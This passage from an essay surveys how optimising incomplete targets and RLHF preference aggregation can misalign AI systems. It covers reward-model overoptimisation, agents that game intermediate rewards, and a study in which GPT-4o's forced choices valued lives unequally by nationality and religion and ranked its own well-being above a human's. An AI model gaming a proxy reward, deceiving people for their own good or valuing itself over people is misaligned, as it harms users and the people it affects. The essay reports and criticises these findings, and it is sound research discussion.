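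An accurate measure can also do harm. Suppose a woman has 100 free minutes each evening and spends *a* of them on a feed and *b* with friends. Her welfare is √*a* + √*b*, so she enjoys both, but each extra minute of either adds less than the one before. The company that runs the feed counts only *a*.

| Minutes on the feed (a) | Minutes with friends (b) | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
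| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Until she reaches 50 minutes, the company benefits her by increasing her time. If it runs a trial that takes her from 20 minutes to 30 and asks how she feels, she will truthfully answer that she is better off. Beyond 50 minutes, her welfare falls while the company's figure keeps rising at the same rate. The last minute lowers her welfare by 0.95, more than she gained in going from 20 minutes to 50.

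Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. They imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose target includes only some of them. If the robot's changes to the world eventually settle, every attribute left out of the target ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could still trade a little of an omitted attribute for more of an included one. Their main theorem states when pursuing a fixed, incomplete target must eventually push the person's utility below any given level. In one of their examples, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the target because the others are harder to measure. Total value rises at first and then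 falls, and it eventually falls whichever two they choose.

The result depends on four conditions. First, more of one thing must mean less of another. If the woman could scroll without giving up any time with friends, more scrolling would never hurt her. Second, the trade must at some point start to lower her welfare. If her welfare were 2a + b, it would rise from 120 at 20 minutes to 200 at 100, and counting only a would be harmless. Third, someone has to push the target far enough, since she is no worse off than at the start until she passes 80 minutes. Fourth, the uncounted attribute must be able to fall a long way. Her welfare can't drop below 10 because her time with friends can't drop below zero, and the theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute with a sufficiently low minimum.

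Real feeds satisfy these conditions only in part. Attention is scarce, but people get bored, go to bed and delete apps, which keeps the company well short of 100 minutes. The theorem gives us good reason to expect trouble from a powerful optimiser with a narrow target, but we can't reliably use it to judge how much trouble there is now.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing anything its target leaves out. This works in theory, but the list of things to protect is long and nobody has written it down. The other is to keep revising the target. When the woman spends 20 minutes on the feed, another minute there adds twice as much to her welfare as another minute with friends, so *a* is a sensible thing to count for now. At 50 minutes the two are equal, and the robot should stop. Revising the target works if the robot gives up uncounted things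 only to gain counted ones, if it changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and if they can still switch it off.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same rise and fall in language models. They treated the scores of one large reward model, a model that rates answers, as correct and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model for an imitation's scores, the original's scores for the language model's answers rose at first and then fell.

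*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a target can fail even though it includes the real goal, because it also rewards an intermediate step. In the main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An agent that stays at the intermediate step repeatedly collects a smaller reward and gets a higher average. Similarly, a dating app tuned to increase conversations as well as couples might keep its users chatting indefinitely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares this difficulty with the economist's problem of how to reward an employee when the employer can observe only some of what the employee does.

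### John and Shelley's step counters

In these examples the target belongs to a company or a machine, and the woman with the free evening still knows that she likes her friends. C. Thi Nguyen is more worried about people who adopt the target themselves. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a relative who had planned a long European holiday with two old friends and was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits to count their steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they had never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than anything else they cared about.

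Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens when someone with rich or still developing values meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it. Using a number as a tool doesn't count, as when a person aims for 10,000 steps a day, asks herself after a few months whether she feels better, and drops the target if she doesn't. Value capture can be hard to spot from outside, since an academic may sincerely say he cares about truth and still judge his articles by their citation counts.

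It can happen to governments too. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, which the UN published with long warnings about how much it simplified. Governments largely ignored the warnings and became intent on improving their rank, although they got no reward for it.

Nguyen suggests three ways in which value capture might harm people. They may lose continuing control over their own values. Very explicit values may be too crude to include everything that matters. And values designed for a large institution may not suit the person who adopts them. He is undecided about the first harm, because people often buy a Fitbit so that it will change what they do, and everyone gets their values partly from others.

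He focuses on how poorly standard values can fit particular people, and uses his own rock climbing as an example. Like most beginners, he first tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. When he began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them gracefully, he came home happy. Someone fully captured by the difficulty scale would have treated the misery as a reason to train harder.

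Institutions can't easily fix this by designing a better metric, because they need one that strangers can apply in the same way everywhere. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it covered less ground where the soil was fertile. The measure reflected what people wanted from land, but only locals could say how big a hide was. Acres are the same size everywhere, so a distant official can administer them, but a family can learn much less from its acreage about whether the land will feed it.

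Experiments support part of this. In 2016 the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin reported that measuring an activity, such as walking or reading, led people to do more of it but enjoy it less. A 2022 review of research found that activity trackers get people to walk roughly 1,800 more steps a day, which may well be worth some lost enjoyment for someone whose doctor has told her to move more.

### What Nguyen grants to metrics, and where *The Score* is weak

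Nguyen thinks value capture is sometimes acceptable. He compares it to outsourcing, which saves effort but gives a worse fit. Cutting carbon emissions and vaccinating a population require millions of people to pursue the same clear target, and he thinks the worse fit is worth accepting there. He sees much less benefit in everyone having the same idea of fitness or of good music. His proposal, "value federalism", is to set some values for everyone, some within communities and some individually, much as a federal country divides its laws between levels of government.

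In his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen develops the argument for general readers by asking why points can make a board game absorbing but a job unbearable. According to "The Score", a 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, his answer is that players control the score in a game, since they can always stop playing or choose another game, whereas an institution imposes its score on people. He again gives metrics some credit. When New York began to count arrests and solved cases in each police precinct, the figures exposed corruption and bias. Officers then learned to improve their figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes.

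The contrast with games leaves out the people who rely on institutions' measurements. A surgeon might find her work more absorbing if she could ignore her patients' death rate, but her patients have good reason to want her to pay attention to it. Grades and safety records also inform strangers, who care less about whether the person being measured enjoys the work.

Removing a metric also gives more power to whoever judges in its place, and that person may be as biased as some of the French supermarket managers were. A student without connections may prefer an impersonal exam to a professor's subtle impression of her. Nguyen's example of the New York police suggests that he knows this, but he sympathises more with people whose rich values are hindered by a metric than with people who need a metric to protect them.

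Nguyen's own story is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says he became obsessed with the rankings of philosophy journals and wrote papers that bored him in order to climb them. He recovered by working on what made him curious, and he now has a professorship and a widely discussed book. Philosophers who followed their curiosity and lost their jobs aren't usually interviewed about it. Nguyen does acknowledge that people can give up a game without losing anything but may lose their income if they ignore their employer's targets.

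### Testing better targets

In the example of the woman with 100 minutes, the right answer is 50 minutes because that maximises her welfare. The company goes wrong by maximising something else. A utilitarian can therefore accept the whole theorem and conclude that feeds and chatbots need better targets, and researchers have tried several.

The obvious alternative to ranking by engagement is ranking by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about 20 tweets for each participant by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and made people happier. They were also less hostile, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced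 the hostility without showing people more of their own side. The study only simulated these rankings, and it had very few tweets to choose from, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked.

People can also describe the feed they want in advance. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who were interviewed about the feed they wanted preferred the result to the baseline by 48 per cent to 29, with the rest neutral. Those who specified a feed by hand showed no clear preference for it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-based feed offered, found the result more satisfying, and still included some entertainment. The researchers had selected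 people whose behaviour differed from their stated wishes, so the study can't show how common that gap is. People may also find it easier to choose reliable news for somebody else than to read it regularly themselves.

Other researchers have tried to reward agreement across political divides. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 American election. One replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Another promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from reliable sources with varied politics.

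Together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is small, but the gap in America has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, and the experiment changed people's feeds only on computers, not phones. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X, so the commercial cost of a less divisive feed may be low. On its own, the ranking based on agreement between the parties did not reduce hostility by a statistically significant amount. Adding news did, and so did promoting constructive posts and demoting outrage.

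Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those whose feeds contained added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being. Someone has to decide how much unpleasantness a user should accept to become slightly less hostile to her neighbours. Her clicks and stated wishes can't settle that, because her neighbours have a stake in it too.

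Optimising for a new target can cause similar problems. If X ranked posts by cross-party approval and optimised hard for it, writers would learn to produce whatever earned that approval, and causes that neither party cares about, such as prison conditions, might disappear from people's feeds. Heylighen argues that nobody could specify a complete measure of what people value, because too many things interact. If he is right, we can only choose between incomplete targets, and the theorem applies to each of them if someone optimises for it hard enough.

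That supports maximising less hard and within limits, rather than giving up maximisation. Heylighen recalls the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many variables within acceptable bounds rather than driving one as high as possible. If the woman always keeps 30 minutes for her friends, the company can get at most 70 minutes of her time, and her welfare ends at 13.8, above where it began. Setting such a limit doesn't require knowing her exact welfare function, but it does require knowing that friends matter.

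John and Shelley are harder to help. Nguyen remarks that there was no "Artbit or Friendbit" to compete with their step counters. If there had been, they might well have gone to the opera and stayed for the long dinner afterwards in order to earn points. Nguyen's relative would have had their company, though perhaps not quite the kind she had wanted.

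## One reward model trained on many people's preferences

When OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for thumbs-up ratings, the main worry was that people may like answers that are bad for them. Even if people liked only what was good for them, OpenAI would still have a problem, because users like different answers and most of them share one model. The usual training method settles these disagreements without anyone having to specify how.

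### From pairs of answers to a score

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, divide it into three steps. First, developers take a language model trained to predict text and train it further on good examples of the task, such as answering questions. Second, the model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, people pick the better answer in each pair, and the developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. Third, they train the language model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty if its answers become too different from those it gave before this step.

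To fit the scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then:

P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, A wins about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If people chose A over B in 60 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is 0.41.

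A single reward model combines many people's preferences into one score for each answer. It takes in the prompt and the answer, but not who is judging. The record is therefore the same whether one person picks A 60 per cent of the time, or sixty people in a hundred always pick A and the other forty never do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the imaginary person whose tastes best fit everyone's choices a "mythical user".

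### Sixty users against forty

Suppose a hundred people ask a chatbot the same question, and it can answer in one of two ways. Sixty of them gain 1 unit of welfare from answer A and nothing from B. The other forty gain 2 units from B and nothing from A. Total welfare is 60 with A and 80 with B, so a utilitarian would choose B. But if everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher and training pushes the chatbot towards A.

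In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argued that reinforcement learning builds a crude utilitarianism into AI, because the system always seeks more reward. Both maximise a quantity, but the reward in RLHF isn't anyone's welfare. So far, RLHF has reflected how many people prefer an answer without accounting for how much each person has at stake, so a utilitarian has as much reason to object as Rawls would.

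*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic hypothetical case. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little reading but leaves some poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

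Collecting more choices wouldn't help. If the forty gained only 1 unit from B, the totals would be 60 and 40 and A would be the right answer, but everybody would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people simply pick whichever answer they prefer, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average utility. They also show that RLHF does rank answers correctly if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same random pattern for every answer. That may be roughly true of minor differences in taste, but it isn't true of the Pell Grant example, where one group differs sharply from the rest on one subject.

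### The Borda count

When there are more than two answers, the winner also depends on which other answers people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

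Add a third answer, C, to the example. All hundred users like it less than B, but the forty still prefer it to A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B also happens to have the larger total, but it wins only because the developers included an answer that is nobody's favourite. The sixty could reverse the result by pretending to prefer C to B.

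Sometimes no set of scores can fit people's choices. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example in which two-thirds of choices favour the first answer over the second, two-thirds favour the second over the third, and two-thirds favour the third over the first. To match these majorities, the first answer would have to score both higher and lower than the third. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model that distinguishes more answers loses less information about people's choices, but may also face more of these cyclical preferences. In their tests the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so a reward model that distinguishes more answers isn't necessarily a better compromise.

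### When hesitation reveals how much people care

Real people don't always pick their favourite, and they are more likely to pick the other option when they care less, so their choices give the developers some information about strength of preference. If each user followed the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own welfare as the scores, the sixty would pick A 73 per cent of the time and the forty would pick B 88 per cent of the time. B would then win by about 51 to 49, as a utilitarian would want. If everyone's choices were twice as sensitive to welfare, A would win again, with about 54 per cent.

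Gölz and colleagues make this assumption about noisy choices and ask how bad the result can be. They define a method's distortion as the best average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by what the method's own model achieves, in the worst case. Each utility lies between 0 and 1, and β measures how sharply choices respond to it. With many possible answers and one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

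(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, this limit is about 2.5, so even the best method might deliver only 40 per cent of the achievable average, however many users it learned from. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a model no permitted rival would beat in a head-to-head vote, matches this limit. RLHF can do much worse, because its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β when training has to keep the model near its starting point. The proof uses a case in which people mostly compared answers that the starting model rarely writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do without that mismatch. These results don't measure how much welfare users lose with actual chatbots.

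*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, RLHF gives the most weight to users who are unsure which answer they prefer and the least to users who are sure. In one of the paper's examples, 70 per cent of users slightly prefer one option and 30 per cent strongly prefer the other. RLHF ranks the majority's option higher no matter how much the others stand to lose.

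They propose fitting the scores in a different way, which ranks answers correctly by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric. In a simulation with AI personas modelled on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But the sixty and the forty don't differ symmetrically from the average, and if they reliably pick their favourites, this method also chooses A.

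### Rules that protect the smaller group

Chakraborty and colleagues try to help minorities directly. They prove that there must be a minimum gap between the model that would suit a group best and the one that RLHF produces from everybody's choices. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. The proof assumes that scores are weighted sums of a fixed set of features. They call the finding an impossibility result, which overstates it a little, since no single model could be ideal for two groups that want different things.

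Their experiments show how badly the smaller group can fare. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. (GPT-4 played the users, and the language models they trained were small even for 2024.)

Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts users into groups according to which of several reward models best explains their choices. It then trains the language model, at each step raising the score of whichever group is doing worst. This is maximin applied to groups. In one test, the resulting model beat the original in 60 per cent of comparisons by the minority's standards, while ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data did so in 45 per cent. The majority also did slightly better.

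*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points to a difficulty with this remedy. Choices reveal only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves the predicted choices unchanged but can change which group seems worst off. The paper proves that only a weighted sum of the groups' scores, perhaps with a constant added, is guaranteed to give the same best model whichever equivalent scores are used. This is a technical reason for adding the scores and doesn't address whether adding them is fair.

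Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that if 50.1 per cent of people prefer answer A, both RLHF and Nash learning will give A every time, unless a constraint on the model prevents it. They want an answer's frequency to reflect how many people rank it first, and they want to limit how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences. Picking a user at random and giving everyone that user's favourite would meet both conditions, but comparisons don't always reveal how many people rank each answer first. Their method works out which first-choice shares fit the comparisons, and it satisfies weaker versions of both conditions. It assumes that everybody can rank all the answers without ties, and its measure of proportionality counts only first choices.

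Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, let a planner choose the rule. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. They prove that finding the model with the greatest total welfare is then a standard optimisation problem, and that the planner can add limits on the harm to any person or group. They measure gains and harms against what each person would get if the model chose at random.

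The rules give quite different results for the sixty and the forty:

| Rule | How often the model gives A | Each of the 60 expects | Each of the 40 expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with nothing holding the model back | always | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Greatest total | never | 0 | 2 | 80 |
| Greatest total, with nobody worse off than under a coin toss | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 70 |
| In proportion to first choices | 60% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 68 |
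| Maximin | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 66.7 |

All the alternatives produce more welfare than RLHF, so in this case protecting the forty doesn't reduce total welfare compared with current practice. But the developers would still have to decide how much the sixty should give up, and they can't work that out from the proofs.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

All these rules start from people's preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

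Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, thinks computer scientists tend to adopt preference utilitarianism because they see optimisation as the core of rationality. His main example is the AI researcher Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Tasioulas illustrates the trade-off objection with a crowd of Roman spectators who want to see lions eat a few Christians. He adds that preferences can be prejudiced or ill-informed, and that ethics has to include the question of what our preferences should be.

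He proposes an ethics that emphasises pluralism, procedures and participation. He uses "pluralism" to mean that values such as justice, friendship and understanding are distinct, and that there may be no best option when they conflict. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the one best career for her. If he is right, a reward model that puts all answers on one scale will sometimes rank answers that have no correct ranking, even if more values are added to the score.

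In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Malaysia. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, and could accept as many as they liked. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. A method that keeps only the winning answer discards the others, even when most people accept them. Chua and colleagues give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people would say 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

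The raters accepted 65 per cent of all the answers. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80 per cent of the prompts would have passed the same test, so the 79 per cent may result from generous rating rather than a plurality of values. However, the raters' written reasons suggest that some of the discarded answers made sense from another cultural standpoint.

Tasioulas's other two points are closer to the attitude objection. He thinks a patient may not care whether a machine diagnosed her, as long as the diagnosis is accurate. But a defendant sentenced by a machine loses something even if the sentence is fair, because the machine isn't a fellow citizen who can answer for the decision. He also thinks a government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would not be giving people good lives, because living well means taking part in worthwhile activities. RLHF lets people participate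 only by picking one of two responses, usually without giving a reason. That may be enough to decide how long a recipe should be, but it seems inadequate for deciding how a machine should treat defendants.

### Judgements about a standard

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also deny that preferences are basic. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a Harsanyi-style sum of preferences adds up the wrong things. They think defenders of RLHF misdescribe it too. Companies typically ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would enjoy, so the raters' choices are judgements about a standard and evidence of what it requires.

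This changes what a 60–40 split among raters means. Siding with the majority may be a sensible way to reduce error when raters judge whether an answer is true, but when they judge whether a joke about a minority is harmful, most may miss what its targets notice at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect, who also tend to know more about it. In another of their examples, most users would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories, but copyright holders might be given a veto because, on Scanlon's principle, they could reasonably reject what the majority wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat such rules as decision procedures, not as criteria of what is right, so a utilitarian could adopt the veto too.

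They conclude that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, helps people with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and may refuse to harm others. Most people could probably agree to that, but they might find it harder to agree on whether a good assistant should tell every student about the Pell Grant.

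### A floor under everyone's preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, oppose both adding up people's preferences and having people negotiate a standard. They argue that even coherent, locally accepted preferences often damage societies, and that people who hold harmful values may end up endorsing those values in the standard they negotiate. Where bribery is normal, for example, a chatbot that matched local preferences would help people pay bribes.

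They want every AI system to meet a minimum standard that no preferences can lower. The system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, and it must be factually accurate, honest and lawful. Developers should test for these qualities without relying on raters' approval, for example by checking how often a model's forecasts come true. Beyond this minimum, systems may adapt to different cultures and values.

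The limits work like the rights in Cowen's theory, because no benefit can justify crossing them. An assistant may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate how well a treatment works, even to get a patient to take her medicine. Kazeev and Phan make honesty a limit rather than part of the score because a system that maximised good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, much as one that maximises approval learns sycophancy.

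This is a strong reply to anyone who would train a model to repeat popular falsehoods, but the floor depends on preferences more than it seems to. Kazeev and Phan describe it as what people want from AI when they reflect, and they accept that developers can't enforce honesty so strictly that users switch to another assistant. The floor also doesn't settle the conflict between the sixty and the forty if A and B are both accurate, honest and legal. Kazeev and Phan leave room for different values there, so the developers still need a rule for such cases.

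### Separate answers and shared consequences

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to make AI reflect the range of people's values instead of an average. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) do this by fitting several reward models so that the share of models that score one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. They prove that a fairly small set of models can come close to this match without information about who belongs to which group. A developer can then show users several answers or a consensus, let them choose a viewpoint, or pick a viewpoint at random in proportion to its support. Halpern and colleagues think the right choice depends on the context.

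If the chatbot's answer can depend on who is asking, the sixty can get A and the forty can get B. Everyone gets the answer that is better for them, and the total is 140, far more than under any rule in the table. The two groups were in conflict only because they had to share an answer. For questions that affect only the person asking, pluralistic alignment therefore answers the trade-off objection by removing the trade-off. However, the company has to learn more about its users, and they may end up hearing only what they already believe. Sometimes a simpler remedy is enough, such as adding a sentence about grants, which richer students can skip.

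Many chatbot answers affect people other than the user. Someone who asks about a quarrel with her sister may get advice that suits her but hurts her sister, and tailoring the advice more closely to her could hurt her sister more. A hospital with one kidney has to choose one patient, even when people disagree about who deserves it. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their rules to people's actual preferences about kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, which both require a shared decision.

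In such cases, pluralistic alignment moves the trade-off to whoever recruits the raters, defines the groups or sets the limit on harm. Even leaving out extreme views requires judgement. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can drop the most unusual reward models with little loss of accuracy. But they call a reward model unusual if it often disagrees with the population, and a model that represents a small group with unusual needs might often disagree. A planner's limit on harm is still better than a weighting that nobody chose, because people can ask her to defend it.

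### Written principles

Some developers now also train models on written principles. In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of principles, and its judgments replace some of the human choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues welcome such methods because they make it clearer that the target is a standard rather than a preference. A principle can also protect people whose preferences would count for little in a pooled vote. "Tell students about financial aid they may need" applies even if few of the raters are poor students, and anyone who disagrees with it can say why.

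How well the principle protects people depends on how developers use it. If they convert the model's verdicts into a score and add it to scores for brevity and friendliness, an answer that violates the principle can still score well by being brief. A rule that rejected every such answer would prevent this, but someone would have to write exceptions to it. Smart and colleagues worry that replacing human raters with models could remove other ways for people to contest the values that AI systems adopt.

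If a company writes the principles alone, Leo XIV's complaint that a few people decide AI's morality applies directly. Developers can ask the public instead, as in a variant called collective constitutional AI, but then they need a way to combine its suggestions. The sixty might outvote the forty again, though the forty could read the principle and challenge it.

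## Language models that put unequal values on human lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that large language models answer questions as if people's lives had different values depending on their nationality, although developers don't usually specify such values and may tell a chatbot to treat people equally. GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and one Nigerian life about twenty. Later experiments suggest that these numbers depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions, and that a model's stated preferences may have little influence on how well it works.

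### From forced choices to an exchange rate

The researchers gave a model two outcomes, A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with a single letter. For example, one outcome might save 10 Nigerians from dying of a terminal illness, and the other might save 50 Americans. They repeated the questions and swapped the options, because the order can affect the answer.

Their main experiments used 500 outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid strike, and 23 models. They then worked out which utilities would best explain each model's choices. In their formula, an outcome's utility varies at random around an average μ, with variance σ²:

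P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the two variances add up to 1, an outcome whose average is 1 higher wins 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fits well only if a model's choices are fairly consistent, and the larger models' choices were. In the largest models, the chance of cyclical preferences among three outcomes was below 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

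To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each nationality:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The utility of saving N people from a group is a × ln(N) + b, where b is the utility of saving one person and a shows how much the number matters. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of people at which their utilities are equal. For example, if a is 1 for both groups and b is 3 higher for Nigerians than for Americans, saving one Nigerian has about the same utility as saving 20 Americans, because ln(20) is about 3. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate is e^((difference in b) ÷ a).

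| Gap in b | Rate if a = 1 | Rate if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 20 | 403 |

A gap of 3 therefore gives a rate of 20 to one or 400 to one, depending on how strongly the model responds to the number of people. A high rate can mean that a model strongly favours one nationality, or that it responds so weakly to the number of people that many Americans are needed to offset a modest preference.

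The curve also shows that a model can maximise utility in this sense without being utilitarian. Saving 10 people instead of 1 adds as much utility as saving 1,000 instead of 100. A model that followed the curve consistently would rather save 32 people for certain than take a gamble with equal chances of saving 1,000 people or 1, although the gamble saves about 500 on average. A utilitarian who thought each life equally worth saving would take the gamble. As in Harsanyi's theorem, "utility" here need not measure anyone's welfare.

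GPT-4o's answers also implied a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life, and they ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that direct questions about such preferences may produce denials. GPT-4o's rankings stayed very similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or included long stretches of unrelated software work. This makes it unlikely that the rankings were caused by one particular wording. But all these checks still required a choice between two outcomes.

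### A neutral option and a reworded question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose the midpoint for every pair. When they removed the midpoint and left four points, its answers again ranked the countries. They conclude that the answers largely result from how researchers ask the question, and warn against treating them as biases of the model itself.

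Their other experiments support the warning. They asked five models survey questions and made changes that shouldn't matter, such as listing the possible answers in reverse or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

Mazeika gave a partial answer in an online discussion of the study. A forced choice can reveal indifference, because a model with no preference may pick A every time, and its choices then split evenly once researchers swap the options. GPT-4o's choices between nationalities didn't split evenly. If an employer says applicants from two countries are equally good but always hires from the same one, we have reason to doubt him. GPT-4o gives neutral answers when it can decline to choose, but leans towards some nationalities when it can't. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings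 and fitted no curves, so their experiment doesn't measure how many lives that leaning is worth.

Another critic in the same discussion reran the experiment with the study's published code, then reworded the question. The original mentioned only the people who survive, and the critic added that the people in the other option would die.

| GPT-4o's implied rate | Original wording | Wording that says who dies |
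|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the inequality disappeared. The critic suspected that the model had treated the original question as a choice of which news would be better to hear. News that doctors have cured an American of malaria is partly bad, because it means someone in America had malaria. If so, a preference for the Nigerian version wouldn't imply that the model values American lives less.

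Mazeika replied that this couldn't explain his results, because he had asked about terminal illness, which exists everywhere, and about people who would otherwise die. He agreed that he should have made clearer whether only one outcome could happen. He also accepted that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one. He compared the answers given without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgements, and thought both could be meaningful.

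If so, the rate of 20 to one reflects a snap judgement. That could still matter in software that has to answer instantly, but many current models reason before they reply, and anyone using one to make decisions about people's lives would have good grounds to let it do so. The revised version of *Utility Engineering* calls the rates "deeply ingrained biases", which is hard to reconcile with a gap that shrinks when the model thinks for longer.

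The claim that GPT-4o values itself above some people is also open to doubt. The study's questions described benefits to "you". The critic found that the smaller GPT-4o-mini valued a year of healthy life for "you" far more than one for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", so the model may not have taken "you" to mean an AI.

### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

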